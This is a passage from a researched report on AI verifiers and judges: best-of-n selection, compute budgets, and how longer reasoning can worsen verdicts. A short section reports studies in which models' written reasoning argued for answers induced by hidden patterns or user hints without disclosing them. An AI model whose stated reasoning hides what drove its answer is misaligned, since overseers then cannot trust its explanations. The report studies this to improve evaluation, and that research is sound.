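Unit tests are also automatic, but they check only particular inputs. Brown and colleagues had an AI model attempt each of the real software issues in SWE-bench Lite up to 250 times, and the share it solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. They counted an issue as solved if any attempt passed the project's tests, so a wrong program that happened to pass would have counted as a success.

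### Picking the highest score

Many verifiers score each candidate instead of accepting or rejecting it, and the system submits the one with the highest score. Scores give the system more information, but with many candidates, success depends on how often the highest-scoring answers are right. A verifier that is accurate on average can still misjudge those answers.

Suppose 30% of candidates are right and score 0.8, 69% are wrong and score 0.3, and 1% are wrong but convincing enough to score 0.95. The table compares submitting the highest-scoring candidate with submitting a random one from those that score above 0.5.

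| Candidates | Coverage | Success, highest score | Success, random pick above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 37% | 97% |
| 400 | Nearly 100% | 2% | 97% |

The verifier and its scores are the same in both columns. A random pick is seldom a convincing wrong answer because right answers scoring above 0.5 outnumber those 30 to 1. The top-score rule picks a convincing wrong answer whenever there is one, and 400 candidates almost always include one. In this example, that rule works best with ten candidates.

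*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment in which best-of-n selection got worse when there were too many candidates. The team built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems, and had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, then trained a direct verifier to predict the label. Picking the top-scoring of 100 solutions to each test problem improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, the success rate rose up to 400 candidates and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search is more likely to turn up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They also found that a small verifier could be nearly as useful as a large one, and suspected that the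 verifier was relying on rough cues instead of checking the work thoroughly.

Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, work out mathematically when such a decline occurs. In their model, candidate answers are numbers drawn at random from a bell curve, and the judge scores each one by how close it is to a target, which may differ from the truth. More candidates always reduce the error if the target is close enough to the truth. If the target is far off, the error grows once the number of candidates passes an optimum.

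For example, suppose the candidates have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the true answer is 11, and the judge's target is 13. The average squared error of a single candidate is 2. With five candidates, the one closest to 13 is usually near 11, and the error falls to about 0.5. With thousands of candidates, one of them is almost exactly 13, and the error approaches 4, twice the error without selection. If the judge's target were 11.2 instead, the error would fall towards 0.04. In both cases a moderate search helps, because choosing the candidate closest to the judge's target moves the choice towards the true answer.

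Halder and Pehlevan also let the system follow the scores less strictly, by drawing a candidate at random with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is a temperature. At a temperature near zero, the system always picks the top-scoring candidate, and at a very high one, every candidate has the same chance. For a fixed number of candidates, there is a best temperature, which is lower for better judges. They also found a best number of candidates and a best temperature when language models answered GSM8K problems and other models scored the answers. In a later conference presentation, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) warn more generally that aggressive selection can backfire when scores vary most widely among the worst answers.

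Picking the top scorer often beats picking at random among accepted answers, but the better rule depends on the task. On the software issues, Iyengar found that picking the top scorer did better than every acceptance threshold tested, with 2 to 16 attempts. On MATH-500, the answer scored highest by Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers, was right 86% to 93% of the time, against about 81% for answers that AI judges had accepted. On the science questions of GPQA, choosing by Weaver score was right about 43% of the time, while using a single judge's verdict on each candidate gave 46% to 49%.

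Combining the verifier's scores with a vote among the candidates protects against a rare wrong answer with a very high score. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared several selection rules on 32 candidates per problem, each scored by a small direct verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. The weighted vote adds up the scores of all candidates with the same final answer. The "pessimistic" rule subtracts a penalty from their average score, and the penalty is larger for answers that few candidates gave.

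| Selection rule | AIME 2025 (maths competition) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no selection | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Highest score | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Most common answer | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Weighted vote | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic rule | 69.1% | 65.6% |

On the competition problems, choosing the most common answer worked better than choosing the one the verifier scored highest, but combining the counts with the verifier's scores worked best. Counting requires final answers that a program can group together, so the two methods that use it don't carry over directly to proofs, essays or most computer programs.

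A judge can also read all the candidates side by side and choose the best one. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) tested this with small Qwen3 reasoning models in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*. The 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 37.9% of the AIME 2025 problems correctly in a single attempt, and at least one of eight attempts was correct on 60.0% of them. When the model chose among its eight attempts, it scored 38.3%, barely better than a random choice, even though it was free to reason at length. Reinforcement learning that rewarded it for choosing a correct solution raised its score to 54.2%, close to the 55.4% of an untrained model nearly five times its size. Like the judges trained on agent records, it gained from learning what to look for.

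### Splitting a budget between generating and verifying

Verification uses computation that could instead generate more candidates. Kim and colleagues compared the two uses by giving reasoning judges 8 candidates per problem and direct judges 64, which took roughly the same total computation. Three models wrote answers to problems from seven maths, science and coding benchmarks, and the system submitted the answer that the judge scored highest for each problem. A single candidate scored 38.2 on average on the benchmarks.

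| Judge | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 8 billion parameters, scores each step | 39.4 | 35.5 |
| Direct, 27 billion, scores the whole answer | 44.8 | 45.4 |
| Direct, 72 billion, scores each step | 48.2 | 50.6 |
| Reasoning, 32 billion, judges the whole answer | 51.1 | – |
| Reasoning, 32 billion, judges the steps and the whole | 52.0 | – |

The best reasoning judge scored higher when choosing from 8 candidates than the best direct judge did when choosing from 64. But it led by only 1.4 points, and the researchers' margin of error for a best-of-8 score is about four points either way. The comparison is clearer when both judges choose from eight candidates. There, the reasoning judge led a direct judge more than twice its size by 3.8 points. When the weakest direct judge in the table chose from 64 candidates, the system did worse than it would have by submitting a single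 unchecked answer.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the performance of reasoning judges declines less as the number of candidates grows. But they tested those judges with at most eight candidates, and most of the direct judges were also still improving at that point. It is unknown whether the reasoning judges would have declined with 64.

A cheap verifier can be the better choice when the budget is small. Montgomery and colleagues measured the cost of generating and checking 32 solutions to a competition problem. Scoring them all with the small direct verifier added 2% to the cost of generating them, while one round of checking by Heimdall, a reasoning verifier, cost over 50% more than the generation. They also combined each verifier with a vote among the candidates on the AIME 2025 problems and compared results at equal total cost. The direct verifier led by 6.1 points with a budget that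 would generate about eight candidates, and by 2.5 points with a budget for about 16. The reasoning verifier went ahead only when the budget exceeded the cost of generating about 35 candidates. By then extra candidates added little, so spending money on better checking helped more.

These results conflict with Kim and colleagues' less than they first appear to. Kim and colleagues let direct judges pick the top scorer, which was also the weak way to use a direct verifier in Montgomery and colleagues' experiment. Kim and colleagues' candidates came from ordinary chat models, whereas Montgomery and colleagues used a reasoning model, whose long solutions mean that each extra candidate takes more compute.

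AI judges have been less useful for guiding a search while an answer is still being written. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested ten judge models and found them about as good as reward models at ranking finished answers. The judges were consistently worse at choosing which partial answers to continue than reward models trained to score individual steps.

Singhi and colleagues (2025), in *When to Solve, When to Verify*, proposed a general rule for dividing the computing budget. According to Iyengar, they found that the best number of candidates grows with the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of verdicts on each to the power 0.39. A tenfold increase in the budget then calls for about 3.7 times as many candidates and 2.5 times as many verdicts on each. Montgomery and colleagues report that in the same study, reasoning verifiers needed up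 to eight times as much computation to match a simple vote among candidates, and gained little over it even with 128 times as much.

Iyengar compared an adapted version of this rule with other fixed rules and with a planner called SPLIT. The planner estimates p, t and f from a small labelled sample, allows them to vary between problems, and uses the success formula to choose a split. The table shows how many percentage points each method fell below the best split in hindsight, when each judge call used as much compute as generating one candidate.

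| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict per candidate | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine verdicts per candidate | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| Singhi and colleagues' exponents, adapted | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Extra verdicts again helped only on GPQA, and they helped more when there were more candidates. Using nine verdicts instead of one raised success by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and by 4.8 points with 64, without counting the extra verdicts against the budget. But always using nine was the worst policy on GPQA, because a small budget then allowed very few candidates.

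The exponents did well on MATH-500 but lost 12 points in a different test, which used MATH problems and a simulated verifier. Iyengar had paired the rule with the most accurate model, whose answers each used about eight times as much of the budget as a smaller model's. The smallest budgets did not cover even one such answer, so the system submitted nothing, while three answers from the smaller model solved 36% of the problems. Always using the strongest model failed for the same reason. The exponents' loss comes from Iyengar's adaptation, since the original study dealt with only one generator at a time.

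Adding a second model for variety helped less than expected because the models tended to fail on the same problems. On MATH, mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with another small model, Gemma-7B, raised coverage by 1.6 points. The gain would have been 5 points if their failures had been independent.

### Stronger generators and fixed tests

A verifier's false-acceptance rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming tasks with a few tests each, and HumanEval+ adds many more tests to the same tasks. Iyengar used the original tests as the verifier and the extended ones as the answer key, and calculated how often wrong programs from 17 models passed the original tests. The rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early chatbot, and 31% for GPT-4o, and it correlated almost perfectly with the models' ability. Ten models on another set of programming tasks showed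 the same pattern.

A likely reason is that a weak model's wrong program often fails on the simplest input, while a strong model's wrong program fails only in unusual cases that a short list of tests leaves out. The strong model also solves the easy tasks, so more of its remaining errors are on tasks with hidden difficulties. The effect on selection can be large. If one program in ten is right and the tests accept every right program, the chance of selecting a right one is at most 88% when the false-acceptance rate is 1.5%, and at most 26% when it is 31%. A test suite that worked well for an older, weaker model may therefore be a poor way to choose among a newer, stronger model's programs.

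For verifiers that give scores, adjusting the threshold can remove the problem. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from a large and a small Llama model, using 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the large model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19, but its right answers also scored higher. After he reset the thresholds so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, the large model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce. Tests that only pass or fail a program have no threshold to adjust, so a developer has to write better tests.

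### More tests from a verifier with the same false belief

An AI verifier can use a larger budget to write extra tests, which seems an obvious way to reduce false acceptances. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, studied what happens when the same information misleads both the verifier and the generator. They added a false sentence, such as a claim that a list is sorted, to the descriptions of programming tasks, but left the tasks themselves and the hidden tests used for scoring unchanged. A model wrote 64 programs for each task, and a verifier that had read the same description wrote tests to choose among them.

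In one task, the chosen program assumed that every number after the first even one was also even. The verifier's tests included no list that broke this assumption, so the program passed. A correct program was among the other 63.

Adding a false sentence to the instructions lowered the accuracy of the selected programs for all five models tested. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 72.0%. Part of the drop came from worse candidates, since the share of tasks with at least one correct program fell from 90.5% to 84.0%. But the system also chose a wrong program when it had a correct one more often, on 12.0% of tasks instead of 4.7%. The share of the verifiers' tests that could expose the false claim fell by 9.6 percentage points for the smallest of three Qwen models and by 18.9 for the largest, while adding a true but irrelevant sentence had little effect. When the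 researchers kept the same candidates and removed the false sentence only from the verifier's instructions, the verifier overlooked fewer correct programs.

He and colleagues then tried several ways of spending more computation on the misled system, using a smaller Qwen model.

| Change | Selected programs that are correct | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.03% | – |
| More tests from the same verifier | 78.00% | 0.97 |
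| More candidates | 76.67% | −0.36 |
| New candidates written to be more robust | 77.70% | 0.67 |
| Separate auditor that does not rely on the false claim | 81.76% | 4.73 |
| The same auditor with a larger budget | 82.43% | 5.40 |

The percentages imply about 150 tasks, so the extra tests rescued only one or two, while the auditor with the larger budget rescued eight. These numbers are small, but the researchers report that the advantage of separate evidence also held for other models and task sets. New candidates included some additional correct programs, but the original verifier rarely chose them. The larger budget added less than a point to the gain the auditor had already made by judging the programs without the false claim.

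## How extra deliberation makes verdicts worse

Extra deliberation sometimes leads an evaluator to a wrong verdict when a quick judgement would have been right. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of research on reasoning models, reports that as reasoning gets longer, accuracy often rises, peaks and then falls. Part of that fall may occur because hard questions draw out longer reasoning. But some experiments changed only the amount or kind of deliberation, and they point to four ways it can do harm. The evaluator can get distracted by features that don't matter, spend the time defending a verdict it has already reached, or give a final score that doesn't show how unsure it was. Some judgements may also get worse when the evaluator tries to put them into words.

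### Attention drifts to the wrong features

In a well-known experiment on overthinking, 49 college students tasted five strawberry jams and rated them. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked some of the students to write down first why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about an unrelated choice. Trained experts had already rated the same jams. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation between students and experts was 0.55 in the group that hadn't analysed the jams and 0.11 in the group that had. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is none.)

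In a second experiment, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler argue that people who search for reasons find ones that are easy to state and give them too much weight. For example, a taster can easily describe how chunky a jam is, even if chunkiness has little to do with how much she enjoys it.

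The same shift could change a verdict on an AI output. Suppose a rater compares two replies, A and B, and scores each for accuracy and tone.

| | Accuracy | Tone | Overall, accuracy counts 80% | Overall, both count 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 9 | 5 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Reply B | 7 | 9 | 7.4 | 8.0 |

Suppose a judge quickly compares two replies, giving accuracy most of the weight, and favours A. If she then writes a paragraph mostly about tone, because tone is easier to describe, she may end up preferring B without having learned anything new about either reply.

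The jam study has weaknesses. The MIT Press Reader points out that most students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have confused the flavours or forgotten them. Five people in an early version gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, but five is too small a sample to be conclusive. Students may also have adjusted their ratings to look consistent with what they had just written.

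Agreement with experts is also a debatable standard for taste. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that an attitude changed by introspection isn't necessarily worse, since it might be better informed. Their study used the students' own satisfaction as the standard. Students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it a few weeks later than students who had simply chosen.

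McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that giving reasons made people worse at an intuitive task but better at an analytical one.

The main evidence on AI models comes from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on tasks designed so that longer reasoning would lower accuracy. The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the first, the prompt told the model how hard to think, with phrases from "don't think" to "ultrathink", and gave most models a token budget. OpenAI's models used their built-in low, medium and high settings instead. In the second, the model answered each question five times, choosing how long to reason each time, and the researchers compared the answers that had the shortest reasoning with those that had the longest.

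One task described two things, such as an apple and an orange, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Between the description and the question, the researchers inserted one to five distractors, either statements about probabilities or pieces of Python code. The table gives the results for three models as their reasoning got longer.

| Distractors and who set the length | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
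|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, researchers | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Stable | No marked fall |
| Maths, model | Similar fall | Slight fall | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Python, researchers | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Rose | Little change |
| Python, model | Smaller fall | Mixed | Little change |

The models often considered the simple answer in their reasoning and then went back to the distractors. They tried to use everything in the prompt, which is useful when all of it is relevant, but the distractors were irrelevant.

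Another version made trivial questions look like famous puzzles. In one prompt, a room held enough people for a 50.7% chance that two shared a birthday, and the question was how many rooms there were. The models recognised the birthday paradox and began to calculate. When the researchers set the reasoning budgets, adding distractors tended to raise accuracy on these questions, especially for o3. Gema and colleagues suggest that the extra text made the puzzle harder to recognise, so the model answered the actual question.

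In all of these tasks, models solve a problem rather than judge someone else's solution. The task closest to judging was predicting 500 students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours when it did little or no reasoning. When it reasoned more, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little, and its errors grew. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse as their reasoning budgets rose, while several other models showed no clear trend. Giving the models 8 or 16 examples of other students with their grades largely removed the problem.

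An AI judge that scores essays also has to decide how much each feature matters, and its reasoning can lead it to the wrong weights. *Reasoning Is Not Free* describes individual cases of this, but not how often it happens. The grade experiment suggests that putting a few already scored outputs in the judge's prompt is an easy way to guard against it.

Gema and colleagues built their tasks to expose failures, so the results don't indicate how common the problem is. On standard arithmetic tests, including one that adds irrelevant information to grade-school problems, the same models stayed accurate as they reasoned longer. The models also date from 2025, and more recent results are mixed but less dramatic. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on simple operations on strings of characters, such as recognising palindromes. Qwen3.6-27B did better with reasoning turned off when the prompt had one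 worked example, while Gemma4-31B performed almost identically in both modes. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped a model work out what a speaker really wanted but made it do worse on some trick questions and some questions about everyday physics.

Long reasoning can also go wrong without any distraction because it has more steps. If each step has a 1% chance of an error that the model never corrects, a chain of 20 steps has an 82% chance of being free of errors, and a chain of 200 steps has a 13% chance. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes earlier work that uses this accumulation of errors to explain why accuracy peaks and then falls, but proposes instead that the cause is a limit on how much text a model can attend to. Gema and colleagues' results on logic puzzles might fit either explanation. When models chose how long to reason, they worked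 through the clues systematically in their shortest attempts, while in their longest they tested one arrangement after another and kept doubting earlier steps. But here too, the errors may have caused the extra length.

### Reasoning defends an early verdict

Rationalisation is reasoning that defends a verdict already reached instead of testing it. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Khemlani and Johnson-Laird showed people two contradictory statements. Some people had to explain how both could be true before judging whether they were consistent, and others judged first and explained afterwards. The people who explained first were worse at recognising the contradiction. Evaluators do something similar when they read an output charitably. The judge in Naik and colleagues' study that supplied a proof's missing justification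 had in effect explained how a flawed proof could be right.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that good reasoners can be better at this kind of defence. In *Ideology, Motivated Reasoning, and Cognitive Reflection* (2013), he gave about 1,750 Americans a short test of whether they check their first intuitions. He told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and told others that sceptics score higher. Liberals and conservatives were each more likely to call the test a good measure of open-mindedness when the claim flattered their own side, and the gap was largest among people who had scored highest on the test.

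Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, asked 1,111 people to interpret a small table of results. The numbers were the same for everyone, but they described either a skin cream or a ban on carrying guns. People who were good with numbers interpreted the skin cream results more accurately than others did. On the gun ban, they did much better when the correct reading suited their politics than when it didn't. They may have accepted a quick reading if they liked it, and used their skill to look for a better one only if they didn't.

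Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) dispute this interpretation in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*. Liberals and conservatives also start with different beliefs about the facts, and it is reasonable to be suspicious of a result that contradicts what you already know. In three studies that adjusted for those beliefs, people still favoured results that suited their political side, but better reasoners did so no more than others. Better reasoners did, however, rely more on their earlier factual beliefs.

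A more basic limit of Kahan's experiments is that they never varied how long the same person had to think. They only compared people who tend to reflect with people who don't. *Fake News, Fast and Slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) did vary thinking time. In its experiments, 1,635 people judged whether news headlines were accurate. They first answered within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, which kept them from thinking much. They then judged the headline again with no time limit and nothing to remember. After deliberating, people believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones, whether or not a headline suited their politics.

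Deliberation lowered people's false-acceptance rate and left their true-acceptance rate about the same, so they became better at telling true headlines from false ones, not just more suspicious. If people had mainly used the extra time to defend their first reaction, belief in politically convenient false headlines should have held steady or risen. But headlines are short, and many false ones are implausible to anyone who stops to think. Raters may find it easier to defend their first reaction to a long, carefully argued answer.

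For AI models, the equivalent question is whether the written reasoning produces the answer or merely accompanies it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong. In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer and there were no worked examples. This lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on average across 13 kinds of task. In both versions, the models' written explanations argued for the wrong answer and almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, which changed the answer often on some tasks and rarely on others. These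 were early models, but *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) still summarises research on the subject as showing that the written reasoning is often not what led to the answer.

Models can also rationalise while gathering evidence. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a study of small AI agents that use search engines and other tools, describes cases in which thinking led the agent to form a strong belief about part of the problem and then rewrite its search query to confirm it. With thinking turned off, the agent sent a neutral query and found the answer in a single search. These examples don't show how often such failures occur. They matter for judges that look things up, because a biased search can return evidence that makes a wrong verdict seem well supported.

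*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found a related shortcut on questions about what other people know or believe. Reasoning models often started from the listed options and looked for a way to justify one. Making a model work out its own answer before matching it to the options reduced the problem. A judge that sees a finished solution is in a similar position, because it can start from that solution and look for a way to justify it. Having the judge solve the problem before reading the solution applies the same remedy, but the study did not test this on judges.

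A developer can check a judge for rationalisation by comparing the score it would give before writing any reasoning with the score it gives at the end. For a judge like Kim and colleagues', both scores can be calculated from the logits of "1" and "0". The comparison is informative only when the early verdict was wrong, because careful checking should leave a correct verdict unchanged. If the judge nearly always keeps its wrong early verdicts, its reasoning may be a defence of a decision already made.

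| Judge (invented figures) | Early verdicts that are right | Right verdicts kept | Wrong verdicts corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defends its first verdict | 80% | 99% | 5% | 80% |
| Tests its first verdict | 80% | 97% | 60% | 90% |

The first judge's reasoning uses more compute and adds almost no accuracy. Jayarao and colleagues' largest judge behaved more like the second in maths and code. Without reasoning, it gave about 23 wrong verdicts per 100 pairs on those tasks, and reasoning must have corrected at least 19 of them, so rationalisation cannot explain much of its behaviour there. On ordinary chat, accuracy rose by only one point, so rationalisation could explain more.

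Liu and colleagues also gave models the task about contradictory statements, and reasoning first did not make most of them worse at it, as it had with people. GPT-4o got 53% right on one set of statements when it answered immediately and 94% when it reasoned first. Asking it to explain how the statements could both be true had almost the same effect as asking it to think step by step. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were among the better models when answering immediately, scored 4 to 5 points lower on the same set when they reasoned first. Liu and colleagues point out that the human participants had no training in logic, while the models had been trained on plenty of it.

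### A final score hides the judge's doubt

An AI judge assigns a probability to every possible score, but most systems keep only the most likely score. Suppose a judge rates two replies from 1 to 9 and assigns these probabilities to each reply's possible scores.

| | Score of 6 | Score of 7 | Score of 8 | Most likely score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 20% | 45% | 35% | 7 | 7.15 |
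| Reply B | 35% | 45% | 20% | 7 | 6.85 |

The most likely score is 7 for both replies, so they tie on that measure, but the average over the judge's score probabilities slightly favors A. If the judge writes an explanation first, it may argue for a 7 each time and then give that score a probability of 98%. Both averages are then close to 7, and the preference for A is gone.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether this happens. The researchers ran four judges on about 3,000 pairs of replies from the RewardBench benchmark, with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. The judges either scored each reply separately or named the better of the two. The table gives accuracy when the researchers used the full set of probabilities.

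| Judge | Separate scores, with explanation | Separate scores, without | Choice of two, with explanation | Choice of two, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

When the judges scored replies separately, all four did better without an explanation, by 6.5 points on average. The gain fell to 1.4 points when the researchers kept only the most likely score, as one would expect if the explanation had mainly removed the small differences between probabilities.

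Direct measurements of the spread support this account. The standard deviation of Llama's probabilities on the nine-point scale was about 0.8 points without an explanation and about 0.5 with one. For GPT-4o, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.3. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge settles on one line of argument and loses its initial uncertainty.

When the three small judges chose between two replies, the explanation instead raised accuracy, by 21 points for Prometheus-2-7B. Comparing two replies at once is harder for a small model, and writing out the steps seems to have helped more than the loss of doubt hurt. The format also helps explain why these results differ from the large gains that Jayarao and colleagues found in maths and code. On that part of RewardBench, an explanation lowered Llama's accuracy from 81.9% to 70.2% when it scored replies separately, but raised it from 64.6% to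 78.3% when it compared them. Jayarao and colleagues also had their judges compare pairs, and they used models trained to reason at length.

A narrower spread is sometimes justified. A judge that recalculates a sum and finds the mistake should be more certain afterwards. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which the same narrowing improved answers to numerical problems. The narrowing does harm when the judge's initial uncertainty reflected information about quality that its reasoning left out, as may happen when one reply is only slightly better written than another.

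Much of the lost spread may reappear as disagreement between runs. If a judge writes several explanations, one may argue for a 6, another for a 7 and another for an 8, each with near certainty. The total variance of its scores is the average variance within a run plus the variance of the average scores across runs. Suppose that an explanation leaves Llama's total spread at 0.81 points but reduces the spread within each run to 0.48. The average scores of different runs must then vary with a standard deviation of

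√(0.81² − 0.48²) = 0.65 points

So a developer who runs the judge once would see a confident score that could easily have been half a point higher or lower. Averaging the scores from several runs, unlike taking a majority vote, would recover some of the lost information. Wang and colleagues did not test averages over several explanations, long reasoning, or more than one prompt for each format. Their judges are also old, so we don't know how large the loss is for a current reasoning judge.

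In Wilson and Schooler's second experiment, students who rated every attribute of every course also discriminated less between the courses. Averaging one great strength with nine ordinary features may make a course look only slightly better than the rest. This narrowing of opinions between courses isn't quite the same as an AI judge losing its doubt, but it would cause the same problem for anyone trying to rank the results.

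### Some judgements resist being put into words

People can recognise a face easily and still describe it badly. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) found that people who wrote a description of a face were later worse at picking it out than people who hadn't. They called this effect verbal overshadowing, and did not find it for a spoken statement, which is easy to put into words.

The effect has replicated better than many findings of its period, though its size depends on timing. Alogna and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in dozens of laboratories. People watched a video of a bank robbery, and some then wrote a description of the robber. In the original study, those who wrote one were 25% worse at identifying him in a line-up. In the new experiments, they were 16% less likely to identify him if they wrote the description 20 minutes after the video, and 4% less likely if they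 wrote it immediately.

Liu and colleagues used this kind of research to predict where reasoning would hurt AI models. They adapted six tasks on which thinking in words makes people do worse, and compared models that answered directly with models that reasoned first. Reasoning first made the models worse on three of the six. In one of these, the model saw 15 strings of letters produced by a hidden set of rules, called an artificial grammar, and had to say whether a new string followed the same rules. In another, it saw a face and had to find the same person among five similar faces.

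| Model | Strings, direct | Strings, reasoning | Faces, direct | Faces, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 54.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | 97.8% | 94.8% |

Guessing would score 50% on the strings and 20% on the faces. On a smaller sample of the string problems, GPT-4o scored 94% answering directly, while the early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%. These are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

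The string task is close to what a judge does, since it asks for an accept or reject verdict based on examples. Similarly, a judge deciding whether a reply sounds like a particular company's writing may recognise the style from a few dozen samples but describe it poorly. If it then writes down two or three rules and applies them, it will be checking the reply against its own poor description.

A third task shows how this can happen. The models had to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each guess. One obvious feature predicted the group for eight of the ten, and the licence plate identified every vehicle. When GPT-4o answered directly, it learned all ten in about three rounds. When it reasoned first, it often never learned them all, and after 15 rounds it was still getting about eight right. It kept applying the obvious rule, although it could see its earlier guesses and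 the correct answers. When the researchers told it firmly to match the licence plates, reasoning first was no longer a disadvantage. The model could reach the right answers by reasoning, but its usual way of reasoning was to look for a general rule.

Liu and colleagues chose these tasks because thinking was already known to hurt people on them, so the results don't show that such losses are common. On the other three tasks, the effect on models was mixed or positive. All but one of the models were ordinary chat models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Reasoning can also help by weakening learned associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) likens the string task to tests for implicit bias, because both depend on associations that a model has absorbed without stating them. If reasoning interferes with such associations,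 it might also weaken stereotypes, and the paper reports that it does in some cases.

The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues made a much stronger claim, which once had wide support, that people make better complex decisions if they stop thinking about them and rely on unconscious thought. In one of their experiments, people read about four imaginary cars, one fact at a time, and then either thought about the choice or solved anagrams for a few minutes. According to The MIT Press Reader, 60% of the distracted group chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who deliberated, which is no better than guessing.

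Later studies mostly failed to find this advantage. Acker's *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making* repeated the experiment with 98 students, combined the results of 17 experiments, and found little evidence for the advantage. *The unconscious thought advantage* (Nieuwenstein and van Rijn, 2012) searched for conditions in which it would appear and reported more failures. *On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) then tested almost 400 people. About 60% chose the best option whether they deliberated or not, and changing the difficulty of the distraction made no difference. The researchers also found that the earlier evidence came mostly from small samples, and concluded that there is no reliable evidence for the advantage.

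The original experiments also put deliberation at a disadvantage. People saw the facts in random order and could not look at them again, so those who deliberated had to rely on a jumbled memory. Liu and colleagues gave AI models a similar choice between four apartments, but kept every fact in the prompt. When one apartment was clearly best, reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95%. Human raters have the same advantage if they can reread an output while they think about it. The failed replications don't affect verbal overshadowing, which concerns the act of describing something and doesn't depend on any claim about unconscious thought.

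### Finding the cause and choosing a remedy

A judge that does worse with more reasoning may have any of these problems, and the remedies differ. For instance, more averaging does not help a judge that relies on the wrong feature. A developer can test for each cause by changing one thing at a time and comparing direct and reasoned verdicts on the same outputs.

| Likely cause | What the developer sees | What to change |
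|---|---|---|
| Attention drifts | Deleting irrelevant material helps reasoned verdicts more than direct ones | Shorten the input, state what counts and how much, and add scored examples |
| Reasoning defends a first verdict | A planted hint changes the verdict, and the reasoning argues for the hinted answer without mentioning it | Have the judge work out its own answer first, or give the check to another evaluator that hasn't seen the hint |
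| The score hides doubt | Each run is nearly certain, but different runs give different scores | Average the scores over several runs, or use a direct judge's full set of probabilities |
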